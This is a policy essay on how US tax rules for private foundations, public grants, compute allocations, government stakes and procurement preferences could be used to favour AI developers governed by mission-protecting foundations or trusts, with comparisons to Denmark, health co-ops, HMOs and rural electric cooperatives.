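An American charity is a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. Schools, churches and hospitals qualify because of what they do. Most others have to pass the one-third public support test. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company and then relies on investment income.

Neither public charities nor private foundations pay ordinary income tax on their charitable income, and donors to both can deduct their gifts, though the limits are tighter for private foundations. But a private foundation doesn't have many donors to watch over it, so Congress imposed extra rules. It must distribute about 5% of the value of its investment assets each year. It may not do most kinds of business with its donors and managers, and it may own only a limited share of any company.

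### The limit on business holdings

A private foundation may hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus the percentage its "disqualified persons" hold. These are mainly its large donors and managers, their families and companies they control. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4943*, Congress adopted the rule in 1969 to make it harder for people to keep control of a business by moving its shares into a foundation. The rule therefore counts both sets of holdings together, so if a founder keeps 20% of the votes, the foundation may hold almost none.

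The limit applies to votes, not the number of shares, so a foundation with half the shares of a class that carries 60% of the votes holds 30%. It may also own any amount of nonvoting stock, provided disqualified persons hold no more than 20% of the votes. The combined limit for the foundation and disqualified persons rises to 35% if the foundation can show that an unrelated person effectively controls the company. In a 1981 ruling, the IRS accepted that one outsider holding the other 65% had effective control, but not that several outsiders did when they had no voting agreement. Both exceptions suit a foundation that has money in a company but little say over it, whereas a foundation meant to protect the company's mission needs a large say.

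A foundation that knowingly buys too many shares gets no time to sell the excess. If a disqualified person's purchase pushes the foundation over the limit, it has 90 days to sell. If a gift or bequest does, it has five years. The IRS can add another five years for an unusually large and complex gift if the foundation has tried hard to sell and could not get a fair price.

After that, the foundation owes a yearly tax of 10% of the value of its excess shares, measured on the day the excess was greatest. In 2006, Congress doubled this rate from 5%, as the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4943* records. If the foundation still has excess shares when the IRS assesses the tax or sends formal notice of it, it owes a further 200% of their value. The 200% tax is in effect an order to sell, because the IRS cancels it if the foundation disposes of the whole excess within a correction period, as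 the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings* explains.

The foundation also cannot sell to a friendly buyer and keep control through conditions on the sale. Under a Treasury regulation (reprinted by CustomsMobile), shares sold with material restrictions on their use still count as the foundation's own.

### A hypothetical foundation with 26% of the votes

Suppose a private foundation holds 26% of the voting stock of an AI company worth $500 billion. Suppose also that every share has one vote, the grace period has ended and no outsider controls the company. If disqualified persons hold no shares, the foundation is 6 percentage points over the 20% limit. That excess is worth $30 billion, so the foundation owes $3 billion in tax for the year. The table shows how quickly the tax rises when the founders also own shares.

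| Votes held by disqualified persons | Foundation's limit | Excess | Value of excess | 10% tax | 200% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 6 points | $30 billion | $3 billion | $60 billion |
| 5% | 15% | 11 points | $55 billion | $5.5 billion | $110 billion |
| 20% | 0% | 26 points | $130 billion | $13 billion | $260 billion |

In the last row, the 200% tax is twice the value of everything the foundation owns in the company.

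A real guardian would probably be even further over the limit, because guardians tend to hold a larger share of the votes than of the equity. The IRS would count a foundation whose special shares elect the whole board as holding all the votes, which would put it 80 percentage points over the limit. Special shares with no claim on profits might have a low taxable value, but a founder would be unwise to rely on that, because control of a $500 billion company is worth a great deal.

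### The exception for wholly owned businesses

In 2018 Congress created an exception for what the U.S. Code calls an "independently-operated philanthropic business". Lawyers usually name it after Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. The foundation must hold all the company's voting stock throughout the year, and must not have purchased any of its stake. Within 120 days of the end of the year, the company must pay the foundation its net operating income, after tax and a reasonable reserve for business needs.

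The remaining conditions concern independence. Large donors to the foundation and their family members may not be directors, managers, employees or contractors of the company, or owe it money. A majority of the foundation's directors must be neither directors or officers of the company nor relatives of a large donor.

This works for a salad dressing company that can pay for its growth from its own sales. An AI developer needs outside investors, and they could hold only nonvoting shares. That alone might not deter investors, since Amazon and Google accept almost voteless stock in Anthropic. But investors also expect to share in the profits, and under this rule the company owes the foundation a sum equal to all its operating income. A fast-growing developer could put much of that income into its reserve, perhaps for years, but investors would still be paying for profits that the law assigns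 to the foundation.

The ban on donors working in the business is another obstacle, because it would exclude a founder who gives the company away but wants to keep running it.

### How the OpenAI Foundation avoids the limit

The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, not a private foundation, despite its name. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as one after the reorganisation of October 2025. Section 4943, which limits private foundations' business holdings, therefore does not stop it from holding about a quarter of the company and appointing every director.

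The OpenAI Foundation is also not subject to the 5% annual payout requirement, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Five percent of its stake's value at the end of 2025 would have been more than $8 billion. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes. Much of the difference is because its wealth is in shares rather than cash. Still, the head of another California foundation called the OpenAI Foundation's first round of grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money".

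Fairly small dividends could change the Foundation's classification. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 puts public support at 86.75% of total support, far above the required third. But total support was only $8.9 million over five years, including $7.7 million in contributions. Dividends increase total support without adding to public support. If contributions stayed the same, about $14 million in extra dividends would bring the public share below a third. About $68 million, or roughly 0.04% of the value of the Foundation's stake, would bring it below a tenth, the minimum under the more lenient version of the test. One rich donor could not easily raise the public share again, because most individual gifts count as public support only up to 2% of total support.

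Gains from selling shares do not enter the calculation. The Foundation thus has a tax reason to fund its grants by selling OpenAI stock rather than by collecting dividends. This is an odd incentive for an owner that is supposed to stay for the long term. The Foundation might be able to keep its status on other grounds, but legislators should not assume that its current classification is permanent.

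If the Foundation became a private foundation, it could argue that the company is part of its charitable work. The limit does not cover a business that is functionally related to a charity's purpose, or an investment made mainly for charitable ends with no significant aim of earning income. The Foundation would have difficulty showing that income is not a significant aim, because OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, has written that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth and the more it can spend on philanthropy.

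### Denmark's tax treatment

Denmark has no equivalent of the 20% limit. A Danish foundation is in principle taxable at the ordinary company rate of 22%, but it can deduct its charitable grants. Dividends from a company in which it owns at least 10% are normally tax-free. A foundation can therefore own a controlling stake indefinitely, collect dividends and give them away while paying little tax. Denmark guards against abuse mostly through the authority that supervises these foundations.

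Taxes may not explain the whole difference between the two countries. American founders can keep control through shares with extra votes, so they need a foundation less. But foundation ownership was common enough in the United States before 1969 that Congress wrote a long transition for it. Under the U.S. Code, foundations that held more than 95% of the votes together with their disqualified persons had a first period of 20 years to reduce the holdings. Those with more than 75% generally had 15 years, and the rest had 10.

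Denmark's lack of a limit also does not guarantee a generous or independent foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that critics of the OpenAI Foundation contrast it with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. These practices partly reflect norms that developed over a long time, and Congress could not create those norms by repealing section 4943.

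### Tax credits for certified companies

Governments can also give tax breaks to the company itself. A public benefit corporation pays federal tax like any other company, and local experiments with more favorable treatment have been very small. The City of Philadelphia's *Sustainable Business Tax Credit*, created in 2009, let certified B Corps and other businesses that the city judged sustainable each take up to $4,000 a year off their local business tax.

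The city limited the number of recipients to 25 in the early years, to 50 for tax years 2017 and 2018, and to 75 from 2019. Even with every place filled, the credit cost no more than $300,000 a year. Some places may have gone unfilled, since the City of Philadelphia (2017) asked for help in making businesses aware of the credit when it announced the increase to 50. The Green Cities' *How Philly is Encouraging Sustainable Business Growth* describes an earlier proposal to double the amount and remove the cap, which was not adopted in that form.

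The credit ended after tax year 2022. In October 2024, a council member introduced a bill to restore it permanently at $8,000, with no limit on the number of recipients, according to PhillyVoice's *City Council to consider restoring tax incentive for sustainable businesses in Philly* (2024). In Philadelphia City Council's *Councilmember Jamie Gauthier Introduces Bill to Restore Sustainable Business Tax Credit*, the owner of one B Corp praises the credit because it "makes business owners feel seen". Recognizing these businesses is a reasonable use of $4,000, but recognition will not change who controls a company.

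A larger credit would not help a developer with no taxable profit unless the government paid it in cash or let the company save it for profitable years. Cutting the tax rate on $10 billion of profit by one percentage point would save a developer $100 million, which is small compared with the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in one offering. Philadelphia's test also had no requirement about who elects the directors, so a federal credit modelled on it could go to a conventional developer with a qualifying certificate.

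### What Congress could change

The strongest reason to keep section 4943 is the behaviour that led Congress to pass it. Before 1969, a family could give shares to its own foundation, deduct the gift, and keep running the company through seats on both boards. If the company then paid small dividends, the charity received little money even though the public had given up tax revenue to support it. Without the rule, an AI founder could do the same and describe the arrangement as a way to protect humanity.

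Gifts of AI stock are already expensive for the Treasury. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*, Aprill describes a double benefit for founders who give shares after a listing. Suppose a founder has shares worth $1 billion that cost almost nothing. Selling them first would trigger federal tax of up to 23.8%, leaving as little as $762 million to give. If the founder gives the shares directly, the founder avoids that tax, the charity receives the full $1 billion, and the founder can deduct that amount from other income, within annual limits. Some members of Congress object to the lost revenue. The benefit exists under current law, but an exception to section 4943 could increase its use by making gifts of controlling stakes practical. The company would still pay corporate tax on its profits.

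Congress could address much of the concern about family control by keeping the independence conditions from the 2018 exception and dropping the requirements that the foundation hold all the votes and receive all the profits. These conditions are demanding. In October 2026, *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, counted only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who did not also sit on the company's board. The 2018 conditions would require six. But they would not stop a founder from filling the foundation's board with friends, since a friend is neither a relative nor an officer of the company.

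The law would need a supervisor for this, and section 4943 already contains two models of supervision. Both concern supporting organisations, which are charities that exist to help other charities. The Treasury may exempt a supporting organisation's holdings if they are consistent with its charitable purpose. Another provision exempts certain holdings that these organisations have kept for the community's benefit since November 2005, as directed by a state attorney general or similar official. An exception for AI guardians could combine the independence conditions with similar supervision.

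It would also need a rule on payouts, or the foundation could hold its shares for decades without giving anything to charity. The usual 5% may be too high. A foundation that sold 5% of its remaining shares every year to meet the requirement would have about 36% of its original shares after 20 years, compared with 82% if it sold 1% a year. A lower rate makes sense where control depends on the number of shares, and the usual rate makes sense where the foundation has separate voting rights.

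An exception for private foundations would not affect the largest existing case, the OpenAI Foundation, which is a public charity and does not need one. In 2006 Congress extended section 4943 to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors advise on grants, and to some supporting organisations. Congress could also apply the independence conditions to any charity that controls a very large business, whatever its classification. That would improve OpenAI's governance more than a new exception would, though the Foundation would need a few years to recruit directors.

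Founders who want the guardian to have only votes can avoid these rules. Anthropic's trust holds a single share with no claim on profits, so it does not need a tax exemption, and section 4943 does not apply because the trust is not a charity. A change in the tax law matters mainly to founders who also want the guardian to own a large part of the company's wealth. That wealth could pay for the guardian's own experts and lawyers, but it would also give the guardian a financial reason to want the company to grow.

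## Conditions on public grants, computing time and investment

A government can use the contracts for grants, loans and computing time to require governance terms that company law leaves to founders. These terms bind only developers that want the support, and the largest developers need little that a public programme can afford. Officials should therefore decide which developers they hope to influence before they design the conditions.

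### Ways to favour mission-driven developers

The simplest method is to let only nonprofits apply. Congress did this in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which set up loans for new health insurance cooperatives, known as CO-OPs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an applicant had to be a nonprofit membership organisation whose members elected most of its directors in contested elections. Existing insurers could not apply, nor could organisations that got 25% or more of their other funding from them. An AI programme would need a similar funding limit to stop conventional developers from collecting grants through charities they finance. A nonprofit-only rule would also exclude Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation with a guardian.

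A preference is more flexible than a requirement. The *Rural Electrification Act of 1936* let U.S. officials lend to almost anyone who would bring power to farms, but required them to give preference to public bodies and cooperative, nonprofit or limited-dividend associations. A modern grant programme would do this with points. If reviewers marked proposals out of 100 and added 10 points for a qualifying mission guardian, a developer with a guardian and a 78-point proposal would beat a conventional developer with an 85-point one. The bonus is therefore the maximum amount of technical quality that the government would give up for better governance, and legislators should set it with that in mind.

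Governments can also offer the money to any developer that accepts certain conditions, such as creating a guardian or giving an existing one access to test results. This rewards mission-driven developers and can also change how conventional ones are governed, if they want the money enough to accept the conditions.

Finally, a government can take shares in return for its support, or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Either can come with contractual rights, such as a right to refuse a sale of the company. (Public seats and vetoes on boards raise problems of their own.)

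### The health insurance cooperatives

The CO-OPs are the closest precedent for financing nonprofit challengers in a market that rich companies already dominate. Congress appropriated $6 billion, then withdrew about $4.9 billion before the insurance exchanges opened in October 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Operated and Oriented Plan (CO-OP) Program* (2016). Officials still lent about $2.4 billion to 23 cooperatives, because the federal budget counts a loan's expected cost rather than its full amount.

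By July 2016, 16 of the 23 health insurance cooperatives had closed or were closing. Fortune (2020) reported that enrolment fell from more than a million people in 2015 to about 128,000 in 2020. Only two cooperatives will sell policies for 2027, according to healthinsurance.org's guide, *Consumer Operated and Oriented Plan (CO-OP)*. The public lost most of what it lent to the early failures. A 2016 report by a Senate subcommittee's majority staff found that the failed cooperatives had repaid none of the $1.2 billion they borrowed, according to the Senate Republican Communications Center's *Whistling Past The Obamacare Co-Op Graveyard*.

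The cooperatives had too little capital to survive ordinary mistakes. GAO, Congress's auditor, compared 22 cooperatives' enrolment with their forecasts. Eight exceeded the forecast, including five that enrolled more than twice the number expected, while ten of the other 14 enrolled less than half. Either error can ruin a new insurer, because too few members cannot cover its fixed costs, and too many at too low a price bring claims it cannot pay.

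The government made things worse. It had promised payments to insurers whose members turned out to be unusually expensive to cover, but paid only 12.5% of what it owed, according to Word & Brown's *$1.2 Billion In Loans to ACA Health Insurance Co-Ops May Be A Loss*. Established insurers could absorb the shortfall. Officials had also approved loans after their own consultant warned that the business plans were inadequate. The law did not let cooperatives spend the loans on marketing. This restriction probably seemed prudent, but it was a serious handicap for little-known insurers.

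The surviving cooperatives needed luck or private help. KFF Health News' *Obamacare Co-Ops Down From 23 to Final ‘3 Little Miracles’* reports that Common Ground, in Wisconsin, was about to close in 2016 when a benefactor it has never named lent it $30 million. In 2025 it joined CareSource, a larger nonprofit insurer that now appoints its whole board. Common Ground remained a nonprofit but lost the member control that the loans were meant to create. The programme's rules forbid borrowers to give up that control, but a 2024 amendment lets officials release a cooperative that has repaid its loans in full. Common Ground presumably left this way.

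### Health maintenance organisations

A health maintenance organisation (HMO) provides its members' medical care for a fixed fee paid in advance. The Health Maintenance Organization Act of 1973 offered grants and loans to start HMOs. It also helped them get customers by requiring employers with at least 25 staff to offer a federally qualified HMO if one operated nearby.

At first the HMO programme worked better than the CO-OP programme. Iglehart (1980), in *The Federal Government as Venture Capitalist*, counted $130 million in grants and $175 million in loan commitments since 1974. The number of HMOs had grown from fewer than 30 in 1970 to 230. Only seven of the 120 that had received federal qualification had lost it, and about 4.4% of the money lent to qualified HMOs was in default. Bad management caused most of the failures, partly because many applicants were community groups with little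 business experience. But 85% of all members belonged to HMOs that had grown without federal money, so the programme accounts for only part of the industry's growth.

Federal funding ended in 1983, and the nonprofit share of HMOs fell from 82% in 1981 to 26% in 1998, according to Consumer Reports' *Considering Causes* (2013). Consumer Reports links the first wave of conversions to the loss of that funding, but those conversions explain only part of the fall. By mid-1985, 136 of nearly 400 HMOs were for-profit, yet only about 25 nonprofits had converted since 1980, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Aches and Pains for HMOs*. New companies founded as for-profits accounted for more of the early change. Requiring funding recipients to stay nonprofit could have prevented the conversions, but not the growth of for-profit competitors.

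The managers who bought converting HMOs often paid very little. California required a converting HMO to give its net worth to charity. When PacifiCare converted in 1984, regulators accepted a value of $360,000, but less than a year later its market value was $45 million. Another HMO, FHP, converted for $38.5 million although a competitor had bid $50 million. The state's attorney general objected, but a judge ruled that the law didn't require competitive bidding or a separate buyer and seller.

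The managers did need capital. A lawyer who handled several conversions told the Los Angeles Times that financial disaster had forced most of those in California. He had worked for the converting companies, but the CO-OPs' later history makes his account plausible. A California bill would have used money from conversions to offer struggling nonprofit HMOs cheap loans as an alternative to converting. An AI programme could keep a similar reserve for recipients that would otherwise have to accept investors' terms.

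### Rural electric cooperatives

In 1935, 10.9% of American farms had electricity. Within two decades more than 90% did, largely because of federal loans to cooperatives. According to NRECA, the cooperatives' trade association, investor-owned utilities had shown no interest in borrowing to serve thinly populated areas. The Rural Electrification Administration, which made the loans, therefore dealt mostly with farmers' groups. In 1937 it drafted a model law that states could adopt to let these groups incorporate.

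Borrowers had up to 25 years to repay, according to Living New Deal's *Rural Electrification Administration (REA) (1935)*, compared with five years for the CO-OPs' start-up loans. Until 1944 the interest rate followed the government's own borrowing costs. The Rural Electrification Administration attributes the programme's early success to the availability of capital, new construction methods and the cooperatives themselves, rather than to subsidised interest. The agency is not a neutral judge of its own record, but its explanation is plausible because farmers whom no private utility would serve needed access to a loan more than they needed a low rate.

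These cooperatives have also remained nonprofit. GAO's *Rural Development* (1997) found that more than 99% of the programme's electricity borrowers were nonprofit cooperatives. Under the 1936 Act, a borrower that has not repaid its loan needs official approval to sell property it acquired under the programme. Cooperatives that keep borrowing to maintain their networks therefore remain under this restriction. Congress has kept the money available, and raised the electric loan programme to $7 billion for fiscal 2026, according to NRECA's *Congress Boosts Funding for RUS Electric Loan Program*.

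The programme had expensive failures too. At the end of September 1996, 12 borrowers in financial trouble owed about $8 billion, almost a quarter of all outstanding electricity loans. The government had written off a further $1.05 billion over five years. Most of the troubled borrowers had invested in nuclear plants that ran over budget or in coal plants for industrial growth that never came. The same agency lent to rural telephone companies, about 72% of them for-profit, and none of those borrowers was in similar trouble. Repayment seems to have depended more on what borrowers built than on whether they were nonprofits. An agency that financed data centres for AI developers would take a similar risk on future demand.

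| Programme | Public money | Competitors | Limit on leaving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health CO-OPs | About $2.4 billion in loans | Established insurers | No conversion; since 2024, exit possible after repayment | 2 of 23 left for 2027 |
| HMOs | $130 million in grants and $175 million in loan commitments by 1980 | For-profit HMOs, increasingly | State charity law, weakly applied | Nonprofit share fell from 82% to 26% |
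| Rural electricity | $32.3 billion in loans outstanding in 1996 | Almost none at first | No sale without consent until repayment | Over 99% of electricity borrowers still nonprofit in 1996 |

The rural cooperatives served customers nobody else wanted, and their lender was willing to wait for repayment. The CO-OPs had neither advantage, and the HMOs lost their federal support just as competition grew. A nonprofit that tried to build the most capable general AI system would be in the CO-OPs' position, but with far richer competitors. The AI work most similar to electrifying farms in 1935 is work that commercial developers neglect because it earns little, such as some safety research or models for languages with few speakers.

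### Writing conditions that hold

Milestones are the easiest condition to enforce, because the government still holds the money. CO-OPs drew their loans in instalments as they met targets in their business plans. They also had to hold their first board election within a year of covering their first member and have a fully compliant board within two years. An AI programme could require a developer to appoint its guardian before the first payment and give the guardian access to test results before the second. This approach suits computing time, since an agency can withhold next month's allocation. The agency cannot recover time the developer has already used, so the contract should set a cash price for that time.

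A right to refuse a change of control protects the mission for longer, but in the rural electricity loans it ends when the borrower repays, and a successful AI developer could repay early. A grant isn't repaid, so the contract has to say how long the condition lasts. Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021 and listed it in 2026, so a five-year condition set at the start would have expired at about the time of the listing, when it mattered most. Fifteen or twenty years would be safer. The condition should also cover the sale or exclusive licensing of model weights, and any agreement with another company under which most of the research staff move there, because a buyer can obtain what is valuable in a developer without buying any shares.

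Clawback, the recovery of money already paid, has little force against recipients that have failed or become very valuable. A CO-OP that broke the rules could have to repay 110% of its loans plus interest, but cooperatives that had failed had nothing left to pay with. A successful developer could easily afford to repay. If a start-up worth $500 million received a $50 million grant, grew until it was worth $10 billion, and then wanted to drop its guardian, repaying 110% would cost it $55 million, or about half of one per cent of its value.

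Warrants that take effect only if the start-up converts would deter conversion more. If the government held warrants over 10% of the start-up's shares at the original price, it could pay $50 million for shares worth $1 billion, ignoring dilution. Other shareholders would bear the loss of about $950 million, which would give them good reason to leave the guardian in place. The US government obtained similar warrants from the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, when it turned $8.9 billion of public support into a stake of about 10%. The warrants cover another 5%, and the government can use them only if Intel ceases to own at least 51% of its contract chipmaking business.

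These warrants give the treasury a reason to welcome a conversion, so the contract should send the proceeds to an independent charity with the same mission. A nonprofit, which has no shares to offer, could instead promise a charity the full value of the business on conversion, as established by open bidding. Such a term would have prevented the sale of PacifiCare for $360,000.

Somebody must also be willing to use these rights. Federal officials kept paying CO-OPs they knew were in severe financial distress, and an agency that has publicly backed a developer will rarely want to declare it in breach. Iglehart saw the same difficulty in the HMO office, which had to finance, promote and regulate HMOs. Giving the attorney general or the developer's own guardian a right to enforce the contract would make enforcement less dependent on the agency that awarded the money.

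### What current AI programmes require

Public AI programmes mostly select users by the kind of institution they belong to and the research they propose. None of the main programmes is known to ask who elects a company's directors or whether a guardian can stop a release.

The National AI Research Resource, a US federal pilot that began in 2024, offers computing time to researchers and educators, including those at nonprofits. Small companies with federal grants can also apply. California Compute, a coalition that supports a public computing service in the state, puts the pilot's capacity at about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips and considers this too little for national research. For comparison, it lists £300 million for a British service open to researchers in the UK and €7 billion for the European Union's supercomputing programme from 2021 to 2027.

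The European "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with technical support, serve start-ups and small companies as well as universities. A charity and a conventional start-up can both qualify. But EU law lets some digital programmes exclude foreign-controlled companies for security reasons, so European officials already have experience checking who controls an applicant. They could use the same documents to check whether a mission guardian controls it.

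California has the best opportunity to include governance conditions from the start. The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, a 2025 law on advanced AI, created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI. The consortium must report by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists no report so far. The consortium must recommend a process for choosing users and projects, according to California Compute's *Coalition Research*. The legislature has not yet appropriated money for the cluster, so it can still make funding depend on a satisfactory process.

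Switzerland avoided choosing a company by having public institutions build the model. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, training methods and data documentation open to everyone. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the training data covered more than 1,000 languages. No investor can vote to change the mission of a public university, although a government can cut its budget. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) describes four models of government involvement: "public options", reliance on contractors, networks of partners, and a fusion of state and company.

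Public money also reaches nonprofit laboratories directly. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build open models for scientists. Nvidia added $77 million in support. The award shows that an agency can favour a nonprofit without any rule about governance. When a grant requires the work to be open, a developer that plans to sell access to its models has less reason to apply.

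Openness and restraint are different goals, however. Once a laboratory releases a model's weights, neither its board nor a guardian can withdraw them. A programme that requires open release should therefore have the guardian review test results first, and should pay in full for work the guardian decides is too dangerous to publish.

### Public shares in AI companies

In 2026, American politicians began discussing public ownership on a much larger scale. In June, President Trump said the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. OpenAI had proposed a Public Wealth Fund, to which it would donate shares, but Anthropic was not taking part. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government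 a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had suggested each leading developer give a 5% stake.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's June valuation of $852 billion, but it would have almost no effect on who runs the company, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. At Anthropic, 5% of the publicly traded class of shares would carry about 2.5% of the general vote, which elects only three of the seven directors. These proposals would share out the gains from AI, but they would make a developer more mission-driven only if the shares came with special rights.

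Sharing the gains may be reason enough for the government to take a stake in an AI developer. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook the civic benefits. But a government with a 5% stake in OpenAI could lose money by regulating it strictly. A safety rule that reduced the company's value by 10% would cost the public fund about $4.3 billion. Governments already have a similar interest because they tax company profits, but a shareholding is more visible, and its price changes every day once the company is listed.

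Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, worries that developers could use public stakes to gain political protection. He would put the shares in a separate fund, outside the control of any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and would limit or suspend their voting rights. The developer would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law, and no promise of a rescue. These terms would reduce the conflict of interest, but they also rule out using the shares to protect a mission. A government therefore has to choose whether a holding will be a passive investment or a means of control, because it is unlikely to serve both purposes well.

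A third possibility is for a government that receives donated shares to pass them, with their votes, to a nonprofit whose mission is to benefit humanity. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that investors around the world should own the companies that develop highly capable general AI. Some classes of shares would carry many more votes than others, and he hopes that such nonprofits would acquire a significant portion. Passing on the donated shares would leave ministers with less influence over the company, and the nonprofit would need the same independence and expertise as any other guardian.

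Small public stakes make more sense in young companies. Kalash cites reports that India may take a stake in the domestic developer Sarvam AI in return for public support, including computing time. A government that helps a company before private investors have settled its charter can ask for a guardian with little burden on anyone. Asking OpenAI for one would mean reopening agreements with shareholders who have invested billions.

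### How much influence $500 million can buy

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A $500 million programme would cover less than 0.06% of that. The commitments stretch over many years, but even if the government repeated the programme annually for a decade, it would cover only about 0.6%. Anthropic took in $500 million every four days, on average, in the first nine months of 2026.

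No leading developer would accept a new guardian, or give more power to an existing one, for money on this scale. A programme large enough to persuade them would cost tens of billions of dollars and would mostly subsidise spending they had already planned. Governments have more influence over them through things that are hard to buy, such as permits and grid connections for data centres, but would need a clear legal basis to refuse these on governance grounds.

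The same $500 million would be a very large sum for everyone else. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour for each chip, it would rent about 23,000 advanced chips for a year, more than four times the capacity of the federal pilot. It could instead give 25 laboratories $20 million each. A new developer may receive its $20 million before it has any venture capital, when a guardian is still easy to create. The grant should be big enough to last until the developer has results to show, because the CO-OPs' experience suggests that underfunded challengers either fail or end up under someone else's control.

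Safety research is the best use of a limited budget. A nonprofit such as LawZero can produce a useful test or a safer design without matching the leading companies' spending. Companies that would never accept a governance condition can also use its methods. If Google adopts a better way to detect deception in AI systems, the public benefits even if the same people still elect Google's board.

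## Preferences and conditions in government purchasing

Governments buy AI systems whether or not they care how the seller is governed, so a purchasing preference costs them only the extra they pay for the preferred supplier. At a premium of 4%, $500 million would cover the extra cost on $12.5 billion of contracts. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest a preference of this kind, for contracts that fund either the development or the use of AI. In 2026, however, the US Department of Defense used its purchasing power against a mission-driven developer, Anthropic, that would not drop two limits on the use of its product. (Rozenshtein filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the case that followed.)

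### How a preference decides who wins

With a price preference, the buyer reduces a qualifying bid by a set percentage when comparing offers, but pays the full price if that bid wins. Suppose a conventional developer bids $100 million and a mission-driven one bids $104 million. With a 5% preference, the buyer evaluates the second bid at $98.8 million (104 × 0.95), so the mission-driven developer wins and the public pays $4 million more than the conventional developer's bid.

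If the government subtracts 5% from a preferred developer's bid before comparing it with a rival's $100 million bid, the preferred developer wins with any bid below about $105.26 million (100 ÷ 0.95). The preference can therefore cover a gap of up to about $5.26 million. Some schemes subtract 5% of the lowest bid instead, which makes the limit exactly $5 million.

A preference can also raise the price without changing the winner. A mission-driven developer that would have won by bidding $99 million might bid $105 million instead if it expects its rival to bid $100 million. Rivals may also stop bidding. *Are Bid Preferences Benign?* (Marion 2007) examines California road contracts, where small firms had a 5% preference on state-funded projects but none on projects with federal money. The work cost 3.8% more where the preference applied, mainly because fewer large, low-cost firms bid.

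Buyers who score quality as well as price can give extra points for governance, but the cost is easy to underestimate. Suppose price is worth 40 points out of 100, and each bidder gets 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price. A bid of $100 million scores 40 on price, and a bid of $114.3 million scores 35. Five points for governance would make up the difference, so the buyer can end up paying about $14.3 million more, compared with about $5 million under a 5% price preference.

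A buyer can also reserve a contract for certain organisations, or let anyone bid and write governance terms into the contract.

| Tool | Most it can add to a $100 million contract | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 5% price preference | About $5.3 million | Too small to make a large company change its structure |
| 5 points for governance, with price worth 40 | About $14.3 million | Hidden cost |
| Reserved contract | No fixed limit | Few bidders |
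| Governance clause | Whatever bidders charge for accepting it | Somebody must enforce it |

If a government let only nonprofit and mission-driven developers bid on a contract for the most capable general AI systems, the main bidders would be OpenAI and Anthropic, and only if both passed the eligibility test. A preference for such developers would not give either company an advantage over the other.

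### Existing preferences and reserved contracts

San Francisco introduced a 4% bid discount for California benefit corporations in 2012. Los Angeles County gives certified social enterprises, such as businesses that employ people who struggle to find work, a 15% preference capped at $150,000, so they get the full 15% only on contracts of up to $1 million. On a $100 million contract, the preference would cover a price gap of 0.15%. Eligibility for either scheme doesn't depend on who elects a company's directors, and nobody appears to have published an evaluation showing that either changed how companies are governed.

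Larger programmes suggest that a generous price preference does not guarantee much uptake. The US government gives small firms in poor areas, known as HUBZone firms, a 10% price preference in open competitions. It aims to spend 3% of its prime contract money with them, but spent about 2.8% in fiscal 2023. Many agencies use purchasing methods to which the preference does not apply, and too few qualifying firms sell what agencies need.

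Reserving contracts for nonprofits has directed more money to them. Under the AbilityOne programme, federal agencies must buy listed goods and services from nonprofits that employ people who are blind or have significant disabilities. More than 400 nonprofits take part, with sales of around $4 billion a year. The programme works because many nonprofits can clean offices or sew uniforms at a reasonable cost. It also makes each nonprofit's income depend on one customer.

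Price preferences work particularly badly for AI because developers sometimes sell at a loss to win users. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's access for $1 per agency. Google then offered its system for 47 cents. A 5% preference would have reduced the $1 bids to 95 cents, still twice Google's price. Awarding points for governance would have more effect, as would comparing bids on their likely cost over several years, including the price after the introductory offer ends.

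### Limits in procurement law

Procurement law exists largely to stop officials from favouring suppliers for reasons unrelated to what they are buying. US federal agencies must generally allow full and open competition, and may restrict it only as far as their needs require or a statute permits. A price preference for mission-driven developers would therefore need an Act of Congress. States have more freedom as buyers, but cannot use contracts to regulate matters that federal law already covers. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because the state was punishing them rather than choosing a supplier.

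EU law requires award criteria to be linked to the subject matter of the contract. The preamble to the 2014 procurement directive rules out requiring bidders to have a general corporate responsibility policy. In a 2012 case about coffee machines, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a Dutch province could favour fair-trade coffee, because that preference concerned the coffee itself. It rejected a separate requirement that bidders show they did business responsibly. A general preference for companies controlled by a charity would probably fail for the same reason.

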